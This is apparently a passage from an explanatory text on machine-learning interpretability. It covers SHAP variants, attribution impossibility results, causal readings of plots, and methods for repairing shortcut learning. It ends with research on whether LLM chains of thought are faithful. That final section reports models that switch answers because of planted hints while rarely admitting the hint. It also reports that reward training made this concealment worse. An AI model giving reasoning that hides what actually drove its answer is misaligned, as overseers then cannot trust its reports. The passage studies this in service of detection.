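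Kumar and colleagues add that the interventional version runs the model on inputs unlike any in its training data. In the storm example, it needs the model's output for a day when the barometers disagree, which never happens. Training doesn't constrain the model's output on such inputs. The functions x1, x2 and x1 · x2 make identical predictions on every real day, but the interventional scores for hall and kitchen are 0.5 and 0 for x1, 0 and 0.5 for x2, and 0.25 each for x1 · x2. The conditional scores are 0.25 each for all three functions. The difficulty with the conditional version is that it requires modeling how the features depend on one another.

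The interventional version seems better for finding shortcuts. Suppose x1 is a hospital tag and x2 is a shadow on the lung, and the two always appear together in the training data. The conditional scores are the same whether the network uses the tag or the shadow. Which one it uses matters for an image that has a tag but no shadow, and the interventional scores describe the network's behaviour in that case.

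*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) similarly assigns interventional scores to debugging and conditional scores to measuring predictive importance in the observed data. It also recommends that researchers state which kind of Shapley value they used, since the literature contains at least four.

Choosing a version does not make a ranking of features stable. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features overlap, no ranking can be faithful to each model, stable across equally good models, and complete (ordering every pair of features). Suppose one model relies more on the hall barometer and an equally accurate one relies more on the kitchen barometer. A ranking that is faithful to each model has to change between them, so it cannot be stable. An analyst can avoid this conflict by calling the two features tied, but the ranking is then no longer complete.

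*The Attribution Impossibility* gives an idealised formula for how large the disagreement can be. If two columns have correlation ρ, boosted trees can score one of them 1/(1 − ρ²) times as high as the other, which is about five times at a correlation of 0.9. A computer has checked the proofs, but that does not show how often models trained on real data disagree this much.

### Models that share a score but behave differently

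Even when everyone agrees on which version of SHAP to use, its scores may not show how a model responds to a change in its inputs. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves this for all attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is *complete* if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on a set of reference inputs. (This differs from the completeness of a ranking.) A method is *linear* if, when a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the score it would get on its own. SHAP has both properties, and so does integrated gradients, a common method for neural networks.

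Completeness ties each score to the model's average output, which can depend on inputs very unlike the one being explained. Suppose a lender's model uses only income, and an applicant's chance of approval equals their income percentile. An applicant at the 50th percentile has a 50% chance, the same as the average applicant, so income gets a score of 0, even though earning more would raise their chance.

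A different model might approve only applicants between the 40th and 60th income percentiles. An applicant at the 50th percentile then has a 100% chance of approval, compared with 20% for the average applicant, so income gets a score of 0.8. Yet a small rise or fall in that applicant's income wouldn't change their chance of approval. Someone who used the score to judge whether a small change in income matters would be wrong about both models.

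The theorem makes this general. Take two ways a model might behave near an input, such as responding to a feature or ignoring it. If the possible models include moderately complex functions made of straight pieces, as neural networks can represent, then for any score there is a model that responds and has that score, and another that ignores the feature and has the same score. Whatever rule a person uses to interpret the scores,

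specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity is the rule's chance of recognising a model that responds, and specificity is its chance of recognising one that doesn't. Each is measured on the model where the rule does worst. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, which already reaches the limit.

The theorem covers the worst case, so it doesn't establish how badly SHAP does on networks trained in practice. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three image. They checked whether attribution scores could show both which direction to move a feature to raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to that feature at all. They found the correct answers by changing each feature by up to 10% of its range and rerunning the network.

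SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME, which depend only on the model's behaviour near the input, did much better on some of the tables. On images, every method performed close to random guessing, but these tests treated each pixel as a separate feature, so they are weak evidence about whether a heat map can pick out a whole hospital tag.

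The theorem has exceptions. An analyst who knows that a model is linear can recover a feature's weight by dividing the feature's score by the distance of its value from the average, provided that distance is not zero. For a small enough change to the input, the gradient gives the right answer.

In other cases, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend asking a precise question and running the model repeatedly to answer it. To find out whether a single feature matters, a tester can try n random values within a distance δ of the original. The test never raises a false alarm, because a model that ignores the feature never changes its output. For a model that responds,

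sensitivity = 1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))^n

where ε is the smallest change in output that the tester cares about and L is the steepest slope the model can have. With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, each run has at least a 40% chance of revealing the response, so five runs will detect it about 92% of the time.

Testing combinations takes many more runs. For ten pixels of a watermark, the same settings require roughly 20,000 runs to reach 90%, and the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of pixels. An explanation that narrows the list can therefore still save work.

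### A correct score and a useless intervention

Suppose an analyst has run these tests and knows that the storm model depends entirely on the hall barometer. Falling air pressure lowers the barometer reading and brings the storm, but the data has no column for air pressure. If someone pushes the needle down by hand, the model will predict a storm, but the weather will stay the same.

The hall barometer's interventional score is still 0.5. The calculation uses the model and the readings, but not the record of storms or any information about what causes them. If barometers did cause storms, the score would be the same. More data from the same house would not show whether they do, because the readings and the storms would still be correlated.

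Counterfactual examples have the same limit. In their review *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Chou, Moreira and colleagues (2021) conclude that the main algorithms for generating them are not grounded in a theory of causation and can present spurious correlations as causes. Suppose a lender tells a rejected borrower that the model would have approved her with another £3,000 of income. This may be correct about what would have caused the model to approve her, but it does not show that the extra income would make her more likely to repay. The criticism applies when the statement is read as a claim about repayment.

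Causal claims about a model's output can also go wrong if they concern something other than its direct inputs. *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning* (2025) points out that an image model's inputs are pixels, but people want explanations in terms of larger features, such as objects. Existing causal methods assume that no unmeasured confounder links the features to the predictions, and this assumption fails for larger features. For example, a network might rate X-rays with a hospital tag as higher risk because the hospital's scanner also produces darker images. Comparing X-rays with and without the tag would then mix the effects of the tag and the darkness, but pasting the tag onto other X-rays would separate them.

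### The Table 2 fallacy

Transparent models can mislead in the same way. The second table in a medical paper often lists regression coefficients for the exposure under study and for other characteristics, such as age and smoking. *The Table 2 Fallacy* (Westreich and Greenland, 2013) warns against the common mistake of interpreting all these coefficients as the same kind of effect.

They imagine a study of whether HIV infection raises the risk of stroke. The model is

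log-odds of stroke = β0 + β1 · HIV + β2 · smoking + β3 · age

In their example, age and smoking affect the risk of both HIV and stroke, so the researchers include them to remove confounding. If there are no other confounders, β1 is the total effect of HIV on stroke risk. But β2 is only part of the effect of smoking. The model compares smokers and non-smokers with the same HIV status, so β2 leaves out any strokes that smoking causes by making HIV infection more likely.

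Suppose, using invented numbers, that smoking adds 4 percentage points to the risk of stroke among people with the same HIV status. Suppose smoking also raises the chance of HIV infection by 20 points, and HIV adds 10 points to the risk of stroke. The total effect of smoking is then 4 + 0.2 × 10 = 6 points, but the table shows 4. Both numbers are correct, but a reader who wants to know what would happen if people stopped smoking needs the total effect.

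Suppose stress leads people to smoke and also causes strokes, but the study did not measure stress. β2 then combines the effect of smoking with that of stress. In Westreich and Greenland's diagram, β1 is still correct, because stress is linked to HIV only through smoking, which the model includes.

The coefficient for age is wrong too, even if age and stress are unrelated in the population. Age and stress both lead people to smoke, so among people who smoke equally heavily, the younger ones tend to be more stressed. When the model compares people of different ages who smoke the same amount, it is therefore also comparing people with different levels of stress. Smoking is a collider here, meaning a variable with two causes, and adjusting for a collider can create a correlation between its causes.

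The researchers need smoking in the model to estimate the effect of HIV, so they cannot fix the table by choosing a single better set of columns. According to *Reflection on modern methods*, estimating the effect of a different exposure generally requires a different model.

In this example, every number in the formula is visible and the model can predict strokes well. Tennant (2020) sums up the lesson in the subtitle of *Table 2 Fallacy*, "why interpretation needs more than transparency". The curves of a generalized additive model need the same care, because each one shows how the prediction changes while the other columns stay fixed. Removing or adding a column can therefore change what the other curves mean, as adding the missing treatment column to the pneumonia data could.

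### When a plot can show an effect in the world

Under some conditions, though, an explanation of an opaque model does estimate a real effect. A partial dependence plot shows how a model's average output changes with one feature. To find its height at a pollution level of 0.6, an analyst sets pollution to 0.6 in every row of the data, keeps the other columns as they are, runs the model on every row, and averages the outputs:

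height at a = (1/n) Σi g(a, ci)

Here g is the model, ci contains the other columns of row i, and n is the number of rows.

Zhao and Hastie noticed that this is the same formula as the back-door adjustment, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed to estimate causal effects without an experiment:

E[Y | do(X = a)] = average over C of E[Y | X = a, C]

The notation do(X = a) means that someone sets X to a, rather than observing that it equals a. C stands for the other columns. The plot matches the causal effect if the model accurately predicts the average outcome for each combination of features and C meets Pearl's back-door criterion.

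The criterion requires that none of the other columns be an effect of X, because holding such a column fixed can hide part of X's effect. The other columns must also block every "back-door path", which broadly means accounting for all the common causes of X and the outcome without opening new links through colliders. So besides the plot, the analyst needs a model that predicts well and a causal diagram drawn from knowledge of the subject. Prediction accuracy is easy to check on new data, but the data alone cannot rule out an unmeasured common cause.

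Zhao and Hastie try this on data about house prices and air pollution in 506 areas around Boston. They assume pollution does not affect any of the other columns, such as crime, the number of rooms or the distance to the city centre. They also need those columns to block every back-door path. They train three kinds of opaque model, and the plots suggest that pollution makes little difference to prices until nitrogen oxides reach about 0.67 on the dataset's scale, where prices drop. Zhao and Hastie don't claim the drop is causal, because some confounding may remain.

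The plot also depends on combinations of values that the data may not contain. When it sets every area's pollution to 0.8, it does so even for quiet suburbs where the air has never been that dirty. Zhao lists adequate overlap between such groups as one of the assumptions for reading the plot causally. The interventional version of SHAP has the same problem with barometers whose readings never differ.

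### Shapley values with a causal graph

In *Causal Shapley Values*, Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020) use knowledge of real-world causes to calculate the scores. They object that interventional Shapley values ignore indirect effects. For example, winter reduces bicycle hire partly by making the weather colder. If a model uses only the temperature, the interventional method gives the season a score of zero, although most people would name winter as a cause.

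They define the value of a set of known features as

v(S) = E[ f(X) | do(XS = xS) ]

The other features now change as they would in the real world if someone set the known features. For example, setting the season changes the likely temperature, but setting the temperature does not change the season.

Suppose a model's output is 10 · x2, and the features x1 and x2 both average zero. When x1 is 1, x2 averages 0.8. The table gives the scores for x1 and x2 when both equal 1, under four assumptions about why the features are correlated.

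| Relation between the features | Interventional | Conditional | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 causes x2 | 0 and 10 | 4 and 6 | 4 and 6 |
| x2 causes x1 | 0 and 10 | 4 and 6 | 0 and 10 |
| A hidden cause drives both | 0 and 10 | 4 and 6 | 0 and 10 |
| Each affects the other | 0 and 10 | 4 and 6 | 4 and 6 |

All four accounts can produce identical data, so the analyst needs outside knowledge to tell which row applies. Heskes and colleagues accept that a complete causal model is rarely available. They ask the analyst only to sort the features into groups, put the groups in causal order, and specify whether the features in each group are correlated because of a hidden common cause or because they affect one another.

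In a study of bicycle hire in Washington, D.C., the assumed causal order was the long-term trend, then the season, then the weather. The study compared two days in 2012, 10 October and 3 December, when the temperature was about 13°C and the model predicted just over 6,000 rentals. The interventional scores were nearly the same for both days and attributed the predictions mainly to the temperature. The causal scores also gave weight to the season, which distinguishes a cool day in October from a mild one in December.

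This seems better for someone who wants to know why demand was high, but it could be worse for someone debugging the model, because a feature can receive credit even though the model's formula ignores it. Heskes and colleagues leave it to future user studies to test whether the scores meet practitioners' needs.

A correct graph of the features is also not enough to establish their effect on the outcome. In the storm example, air pressure drives both barometers, so the causal scores are again 0.5 for the hall and 0 for the kitchen. These scores correctly describe how setting each barometer affects the forecast. To learn how setting a barometer affects the weather, the analyst would also have to include the storm in the graph.

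### Explanations as a source of hypotheses

An explanation can still help someone discover a cause by suggesting what to investigate. The economists who originally collected the Boston data had assumed that the value of a house changes smoothly with air quality. Zhao and Hastie's plots suggested a threshold instead, which a researcher might not otherwise have thought to look for.

Explanations can also contradict what experts already know, as the asthma rule did in the pneumonia data. The conflict does not reveal the cause, but it gives people a reason to look for it.

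Agreement with expert knowledge is weaker evidence that a feature is a cause. A meteorologist would find it reasonable for a model to predict storms when a barometer falls, but the barometer's importance score would look just as reasonable to someone who believed that barometers cause storms.

Testing a causal hypothesis requires a different kind of evidence. In the house price example, a researcher could look for areas where a factory closed or traffic was rerouted, and pollution fell from above 0.67 to below it as a result. If prices there rose more than in similar areas where pollution had not changed, the threshold would be more credible. If they didn't, the drop in the plot probably came from something else about the most polluted areas.

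## Can a fault be corrected once it is found?

Suppose an engineer has confirmed that a network for diagnosing pneumonia relies on a hospital's metal tag in the X-rays. She can retrain the network on changed data, for example by pasting the tag onto X-rays of healthy patients, or retrain it with a penalty for responding to the area around the tag. She can also suppress the direction in the network's internal activity that represents the tag, without retraining. If the model were instead a sum of readable curves, one for each input, she could edit the faulty curve by hand.

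The simplest change to the data is to delete every affected picture, but Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, point out that this also discards the pictures' useful content. About a fifth of the horse photographs that Lapuschkin and colleagues studied had a source tag, and all of those would be lost. Another option is to keep them and add the tag to pictures of the other classes, until it is equally common in every class and no longer predicts any of them. This requires adding the shortcut realistically, which is easy for a tag but hard for low bone density.

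### Deleting a feature

Deleting a faulty column from a table of data and retraining the model can fail to correct the fault when another column carries the same information. If a hospital deletes its asthma column but keeps one for inhaler prescriptions, the retrained model can wrongly rate patients with inhalers as low risk instead, and fewer people would think to check that column.

Deleting a spurious feature can also make predictions worse, even when the feature contains no extra information. Khani and Liang (2020) show this with a small linear model in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*. The correct answer is y = 2a + 2b + 2c, and the spurious feature is s = a + 2b − 2c. The only training example has a = 1, b = 0 and c = 0, so s = 1 and y = 2. Many formulas fit this example, and gradient descent tends to find the one with the smallest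 sum of squared weights.

| Model | Formula it learns | Prediction for a = 1, b = 1, c = 0 | Prediction for a = 1, b = 0, c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With s | a + s | 4 | 0 |
| Without s | 2a | 2 | 2 |
| Correct answer | 2a + 2b + 2c | 4 | 4 |

The training example contains no information about b or c, so the model without s does not use them. Using s amounts to a guess about both, which is right for b and wrong for c. Deleting s therefore makes predictions less accurate for people who differ in b and more accurate for people who differ in c.

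Khani and Liang prove a general version for linear models with more features than training examples. Roughly, deleting the spurious feature increases the error when that feature is related to the label in the same way in the parts of the data that training covered and the parts it did not. Deletion can still increase the error when the dataset is balanced so that the feature and the label are unrelated. In one of their experiments, the difference in error shrank as they added training examples, because the data left less of the model undetermined.

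They also trained networks on 1,000 photographs of celebrities to predict who was wearing lipstick. One network received a separate input indicating whether the person wore earrings, and another did not. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over 50 runs. The last column shows results for a remedy called robust self-training. The network with the earrings input labels 50,000 further photographs, and a network without that input learns from both these labels and the original ones.

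| Group | Share of photographs | With earrings input | Without it | Without it, self-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0 | 85.4 | 82.0 | 83.4 |
| Earrings only | 3.4 | 33.3 | 59.1 | 58.7 |
| Lipstick only | 28.8 | 79.6 | 85.2 | 84.8 |
| Both | 15.8 | 95.0 | 84.1 | 85.2 |
| Everyone | 100 | 83.5 | 82.5 | 83.2 |

Deleting the input lowered overall accuracy by one percentage point, but accuracy rose by 26 points for people with earrings only and fell by 11 points for people with both. Self-training recovered most of the overall loss and kept nearly all of the gain for the smallest group. However, the earrings were still visible in the photographs, so a network without the separate input could have learned to detect them.

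The trade-off was worse in a model that detects toxic comments. When Khani and Liang replaced identity words with a neutral placeholder, accuracy on harmless comments containing "gay" rose by 19 points, but accuracy on toxic comments containing it fell by 40. Some of the lost accuracy may not matter, because the human labels were biased; for example, someone had labelled the comment "username is gay" as toxic.

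Removing one shortcut can make a model rely more on another, much as removing a column that gives weight in pounds makes it rely more on the column in kilograms. Khani and Liang prove that this can happen in linear models and found a small effect in the celebrity photographs. A network that received both hair colour and earrings as inputs was right for 37.0% of people with earrings only, compared with 33.3% when hair colour was removed from the inputs.

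### Editing a curve

In a generalized additive model, each curve works as a lookup table, so a person can change an entry without retraining the model. The invented pneumonia model subtracted about 0.75 from the log-odds of death for patients with asthma, but for deciding whom to send home it should have added about 0.46. Correcting that entry raises the predicted risk for an otherwise typical asthma patient from 5% to 15% and leaves predictions for patients without asthma unchanged.

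Because the model is not retrained after the edit, an inhaler column cannot take on the effect later, but it may already hold part of it. If training had split the effect into −0.5 for asthma and −0.25 for inhalers, correcting only the asthma entry would leave the inhaler curve lowering the predicted risk, so the editor has to check every overlapping column.

The editor also has to find the right number. The hospital's records can't provide it because they don't show what happens to asthma patients who go untreated, so a doctor would have to estimate the 0.46 from other evidence. Editing can't fix some faults, such as the one caused by filling in missing lung measurements with the average.

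The corrected model will then look worse on an ordinary test, and a developer who judged the correction by that test would undo it. Among 1,000 new asthma patients at the same hospital, the model predicts 150 deaths, but the hospital still sends these patients to intensive care, so only about 50 die.

### Penalising the wrong reasons

A neural network has no curve to edit, but a developer can change what its training rewards. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, ask a person to mark the inputs that should not matter, such as the pixels of a watermark, and then minimise

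loss = Σn Σk −ynk log(ŷnk) + λ1 Σn Σd [ And · ∂/∂xnd Σk log(ŷnk) ]² + λ2 Σi θi²

The first term is the usual penalty for wrong predictions, where y_nk is 1 if example n belongs to class k and 0 otherwise, and ŷ_nk is the probability the network gives that class. The last term keeps the parameters θ small. The middle term is new. In it, A_nd is 1 if the person has marked input d of example n as irrelevant, and the derivative measures how quickly the network's log-probabilities change with that input. With λ_1 = 1,000, which Ross and colleagues used in most experiments, a derivative of 0.1 at one marked pixel adds 1,000 × 0.1² = 10 to the loss.

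They tested the method on pictures of handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. In the training pictures the shade of the square indicated the digit, and in the test pictures it was random. An ordinary network scored 99.6% in training and 55% in the test. When they marked the squares as irrelevant and used the penalty, test accuracy rose to about 96%, the level the same kind of network reaches on digits without squares.

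Marking images takes work, but not every image needs it. In an experiment with tiny coloured images, marking about 5% was enough to make the network switch from one rule to another. Marking fifty images (0.2%) was enough when every training batch included some of them.

The strength of the penalty, λ1, is hard to choose, because a network that still uses the shortcut may score better on validation data that contains it. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ1 until the first two terms of the loss are about equal. If λ1 is far too high, the network stops learning the task and does no better than guessing.

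When nobody knows which inputs to mark, one suggestion is to train a network, mark the inputs it relies on most, train a second network that has to work without them, and repeat. An expert then chooses among the networks. On the digits with squares, the second network already recovered normal accuracy. The expert still has to recognise which network relies on the right inputs, and many people in the experiments on unknown faults struggled with that kind of judgement.

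A more basic weakness of the penalty is that a slope describes only very small changes. A network's output could be flat around every training picture and still change when the square goes from light to dark. Anders and colleagues conclude that methods based on an extra loss term offer no general guarantee of a real correction, citing research in which people altered models to produce almost any heat map without changing the predictions.

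### Suppressing a direction inside the network

Marking pixels doesn't work well for a shortcut that is spread across the whole picture, such as the colour tint of one hospital's tissue slides. Anders and colleagues instead use a concept vector, the internal direction that separates pictures with the shortcut from pictures without it. Their method P-ClArC, short for projective class artifact compensation, inserts one extra step after a chosen layer:

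h(a) = a − v (v · a) + v (v · z)

Here a is the layer's activity for a picture, v is the concept vector scaled to length 1, and z is the average activity for clean pictures. The step replaces the part of a that lies along v with the same part of z. Later layers then receive the same amount of "tag" for every picture.

Suppose the layer's activity is only two numbers, the tag direction is v = (1, 0), and the clean average is z = (0, 5). A tagged picture with activity (4, 7) becomes (0, 7), as if the tag were gone. But suppose lung disease moves the activity along (0.6, 0.8), which partly overlaps with the tag direction. A patient with a disease strength of 10 has activity (6, 8). The projection changes this to (0, 8), which removes some of the disease signal and lowers the reading along the disease direction from 10 to 6.4. P-ClArC avoids this only if every other concept lies at right angles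 to v, which Anders and colleagues call a strong assumption.

Delzer and Bender also note that the projection applies to every class, although a feature such as water can be a shortcut for "duck" and good evidence for "lake". If developers train the network further after the projection, they have to freeze the earlier layers. Otherwise those layers can learn to represent the tag in a new direction that the projection misses.

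A later variant, RR-ClArC, combines the concept vector with the idea of penalising wrong reasons. It fine-tunes the network with the extra loss

(∇f(a) · v)²

where f(a) is the output that the later layers compute from a. This discourages the output from changing when activity moves along v, and developers can apply it to selected classes only. Both variants depend on the quality of v, so if the direction is partly wrong, they may suppress too little of the shortcut or too much of something else.

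### Generating the missing examples

Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) changes the data, using explanations to decide what to add. For example, a network that should recognise smiles may rely on a watermark that is usually bolder on smiling faces. An image generator looks for a small, realistic change to an unsmiling face that makes the network classify it as smiling. A teacher, ideally a human expert, then looks at the result.

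If the generator has changed the mouth, the teacher agrees that the person is now smiling, and CFKD discards the picture. If the generator has only made the watermark bolder, the teacher still says "not smiling", and CFKD adds the picture to the training data with that label. The original data had very few unsmiling faces with bold watermarks, and each mistake the teacher catches adds one. With enough of them, the watermark stops predicting the label, and the developer fine-tunes the network on the enlarged dataset.

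CFKD can work even if the original data contained no such faces, and it doesn't need anyone to label the watermarks in advance. Its drawbacks are the computing time it needs and the difficulty of generating changes that are small and realistic but still visible to the teacher.

### Five repairs on nine problems

Delzer and Bender compared CFKD, P-ClArC and RR-ClArC with two methods that use no explanations. Group DRO (group distributionally robust optimization) gives groups with high errors extra weight during training. DFR (deep feature reweighting) retrains only the network's last layer, using equal numbers of pictures from every group. It assumes the earlier layers already detect the right features but the last layer gives them too little weight.

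They used five image datasets, each with two classes and one known shortcut.

| Dataset | What the network should use | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Squares | Brightness of a small square | Brightness of the background |
| Smiling | The person's expression | Boldness of a watermark |
| Blond | Hair colour | The person's sex |
| Camelyon17 | Signs of cancer in tissue | Colour tint from the hospital |
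| Follicles | Layers of cells around an egg | Size of the follicle |

The first four datasets came in two versions. In the symmetric version, 98% of the pictures in each class had the shortcut value associated with that class. In the asymmetric version, only one class had this imbalance, and the other was evenly split. Each version had 800 training and 200 validation pictures, so a minority group, such as unsmiling faces with bold watermarks, had eight training pictures and two validation pictures. The Follicles dataset kept its natural correlation, and its smallest group had 93 training pictures.

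In each setting, every method started from the same faulty network. All methods except CFKD also received the true group of every picture. The next table gives average group accuracy, the mean of the accuracies in the four groups of test pictures. The averages in the last row are calculated from the other rows.

| Setting | Uncorrected | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
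| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | 94.5 | 79.6 | 78.6 | 61.3 | 52.1 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | 91.5 | 92.4 | 85.2 | 77.1 | 73.9 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | 79.6 | 68.7 | 65.9 | 56.3 | 57.5 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 | 86.6 | 80.5 | 65.6 | 64.0 | 58.2 |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 | 79.1 | 74.5 | 74.4 | 73.0 | 73.1 |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 | 87.2 | 78.6 | 77.1 | 77.2 | 76.9 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 | 78.7 | 81.3 | 72.1 | 72.6 | 63.2 |
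| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 | 75.4 | 75.1 | 81.5 | 81.0 | 81.8 |
| Follicles | 72.5 | 83.9 | 79.8 | 76.6 | 79.2 | 82.7 |
| Average | 64.7 | 84.1 | 78.9 | 75.2 | 71.3 | 68.8 |

CFKD had the highest score in six of the nine settings and was the only method that did much to improve the score on Blond. It brought no improvement on asymmetric Camelyon17. Delzer and Benderexamined the altered tissue images but could not work out why, since judging such images takes expert knowledge.

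Worst-group accuracy gives a less flattering picture.

| Setting | Uncorrected | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 1.8 | 88.3 | 53.6 | 37.3 | 50.3 | 4.8 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 12.0 | 78.0 | 81.0 | 63.0 | 58.8 | 50.0 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 7.3 | 51.2 | 32.6 | 27.6 | 4.8 | 34.1 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 1.0 | 84.4 | 65.4 | 14.3 | 42.7 | 1.5 |
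| Blond, symmetric | 38.2 | 52.1 | 55.8 | 38.8 | 39.4 | 35.8 |
| Blond, asymmetric | 40.6 | 67.9 | 66.1 | 55.8 | 43.0 | 41.8 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 9.2 | 45.9 | 68.7 | 62.6 | 53.9 | 23.0 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 42.1 | 36.2 | 54.9 | 65.3 | 75.6 | 60.5 |
| Follicles | 48.1 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 70.8 |
| Average | 22.3 | 63.4 | 60.5 | 47.9 | 48.4 | 35.8 |

On this measure, CFKD led in only four settings, and on asymmetric Camelyon17 it lowered the worst group's accuracy. CFKD's average lead over RR-ClArC shrank from about five points to three. Group DRO, which doesn't use explanations, did as well as P-ClArC. Several of the repaired networks would still be unusable. After CFKD, the network for symmetric Smiling classified only about half of its worst group correctly, no better than chance.

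### Finding the groups to repair

Because developers rarely have group labels, Delzer and Bender repeated the comparison with group labels from SpRAy, which sorts heat maps by similarity. These labels were reliable only for Squares, which has the simplest shortcut. On symmetric Smiling, only six of the 30 pictures that SpRAy grouped as unsmiling faces with bold watermarks belonged there. In four of the nine settings, including both versions of Blond, the researchers could not get usable labels for all the groups.

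Even the usable labels depended on people, because automatic clustering almost never worked. The researchers plotted each heat map as a point and outlined the groups by eye. They already knew which shortcut to look for, and they doubt that someone who didn't could get the same results.

Some of SpRAy's failures would still be useful to an engineer looking for unknown faults. On Camelyon17 it picked out tissue images with a black bar across them, and on Blond it grouped people by background colour. Both features may have been further shortcuts that had arisen by chance in the small samples, but finding them didn't help to repair the shortcut under study.

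Repairs usually worked less well with SpRAy's labels. The drop was largest for RR-ClArC, whose average group accuracy fell from 68.7% to 57.0% on symmetric Smiling. On Follicles it fell from 79.8% to 68.8%, below the uncorrected network's 72.5%. CFKD was unaffected because it doesn't use group labels.

The shortage of minority pictures also made it hard to choose between versions of a repair. With two validation pictures in a group, a network can score only 0%, 50% or 100% on it. A network that is right half the time has a one in four chance of getting both right. If a developer tries 20 such networks and their errors are independent, at least one will almost certainly get both right. The risk of picking a version that did well by chance was especially high for P-ClArC and RR-ClArC, which have many settings to try. On asymmetric Blond, applying P-ClArC's projection at the first layer looked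 better on the validation pictures, but applying it at the sixth worked better on the test pictures.

### How fair was the comparison?

Delzer and Bender used a network in place of a human expert as CFKD's teacher. They had trained it on balanced data, in which the shortcut did not predict the label, so CFKD benefited indirectly from data the other methods never received. A human expert would have had to judge four altered pictures for each of 1,000 originals, and might have made mistakes, particularly on tissue slides. The other methods also had an advantage in the main comparison, because they received the true groups. The scores therefore depend partly on which kind of ideal help is more useful.

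The test conditions were unusually hard for DFR. In every setting except Follicles, it had only 32 balanced pictures, eight from each group. They came from the training data, and the faulty network usually classified them all correctly, which left almost no error for DFR to learn from. DFR's developers recommend using pictures the network has not seen. On Follicles, DFR had 372 balanced pictures and came second with 82.7%. CFKD's lead of 1.2 points there could easily be due to chance, because the test set had only about 150 pictures. Group DRO also had to correct a finished network, although developers normally use it from the start of training.

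Bender helped develop CFKD, and both researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper about it. They report its failures, and they tuned P-ClArC and RR-ClArC far more thoroughly than CFKD, which should have favoured those two methods. Still, the result would be more convincing if an independent group repeated it with human teachers. The study also trained only one faulty network per setting, so we can't tell how much the scores would change with a different random seed.

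Delzer and Bender conclude that explanation-based methods generally outperform the others. Their averages support this for very small datasets with strong shortcuts. The researchers chose or already knew every shortcut, so the result applies to correcting shortcuts and provides little evidence about finding them.

### Checking a repair

A more direct way to check a repair than test accuracy is to change only the shortcut and see whether the model's prediction changes. Accuracy on data that still has the original shortcut can't confirm a repair, and may fall when the repair works, as it did for the edited asthma curve. Khani and Liang measure sensitivity to the shortcut with robust accuracy, which counts a prediction as correct only if it stays correct for every value of the spurious feature. Their lipstick network with the earrings input had an ordinary accuracy of 83.5% and a robust accuracy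 of 66.7%.

The check has to change the shortcut in every form the model can use. For the network without the earrings input, robust accuracy automatically equals ordinary accuracy, because there is no earrings entry to change. Testing whether that network uses earrings in the photographs would require editing the photographs to add and remove them.

A tester should also compare each group's accuracy before and after the repair, including groups that were doing well. In Delzer and Bender's study, DFR raised average accuracy on symmetric Blond from 72.7% to 73.1% but lowered the worst group's accuracy from 38.2% to 35.8%. Such comparisons need enough pictures, because with 100 pictures in a group and an accuracy of 70%, the margin of error is about nine percentage points either way.

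Evidence that a repair worked should come from something the repair did not optimise. If training has penalised slopes at a watermark, the penalty can remove the watermark from the gradient map even if the network still responds to large changes in it. Similarly, if CFKD's teacher can't recognise a shortcut, having the same teacher check the repaired network won't reveal it. New pictures from a hospital where the shortcut doesn't match the diagnosis would be a better test. The engineer should then repeat her original search for shortcuts, because a network that no longer relies on the tag may now rely more on the lettering beside it.

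Even new patients from another hospital may not be enough to test the asthma curve. If that hospital also sends people with asthma straight to intensive care, the faulty curve will again look accurate. The useful test would use records from places or periods in which asthma patients received the same care as everyone else.

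## What can be detected inside large language models?

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on enormous amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. With further training, it can answer questions and follow instructions. Companies now use LLMs to screen job applicants.

Checking an LLM for faults is harder than checking a model of patient records. An LLM has no asthma column whose curve a doctor could inspect, because the same fact can appear as "asthmatic", "uses an inhaler" or a remark in a discharge letter. Nobody can read all the training text to find the pattern behind a fault. But an LLM can write out reasons for its answer, which the earlier models couldn't.

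Many recent LLMs, known as reasoning models, write a long "chain of thought" before they answer. If that text is faithful, meaning that it reports what influenced the answer, people could find a bias just by reading it.

### Planting a hint

To test whether a model's chain of thought reveals what influenced its answer, researchers ask it a multiple-choice question, then ask again with a hint, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C, they check whether its chain of thought mentions the remark.

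In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), the AI company Anthropic tested whether models acknowledge the hints that influence their answers. According to Young's summary in *Lie to Me* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Training that rewarded correct-looking answers made models use hints more, but they mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time.

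Young repeated the test on 12 models whose parameters anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 runs, about 29% of the runs with a hint. The share of these changed answers in which the model acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Among the kinds of hint, the share was lowest, at 35.5%, for those that presented an answer as the model's own earlier one. It was 53.9% for hints that gave the user's opinion.

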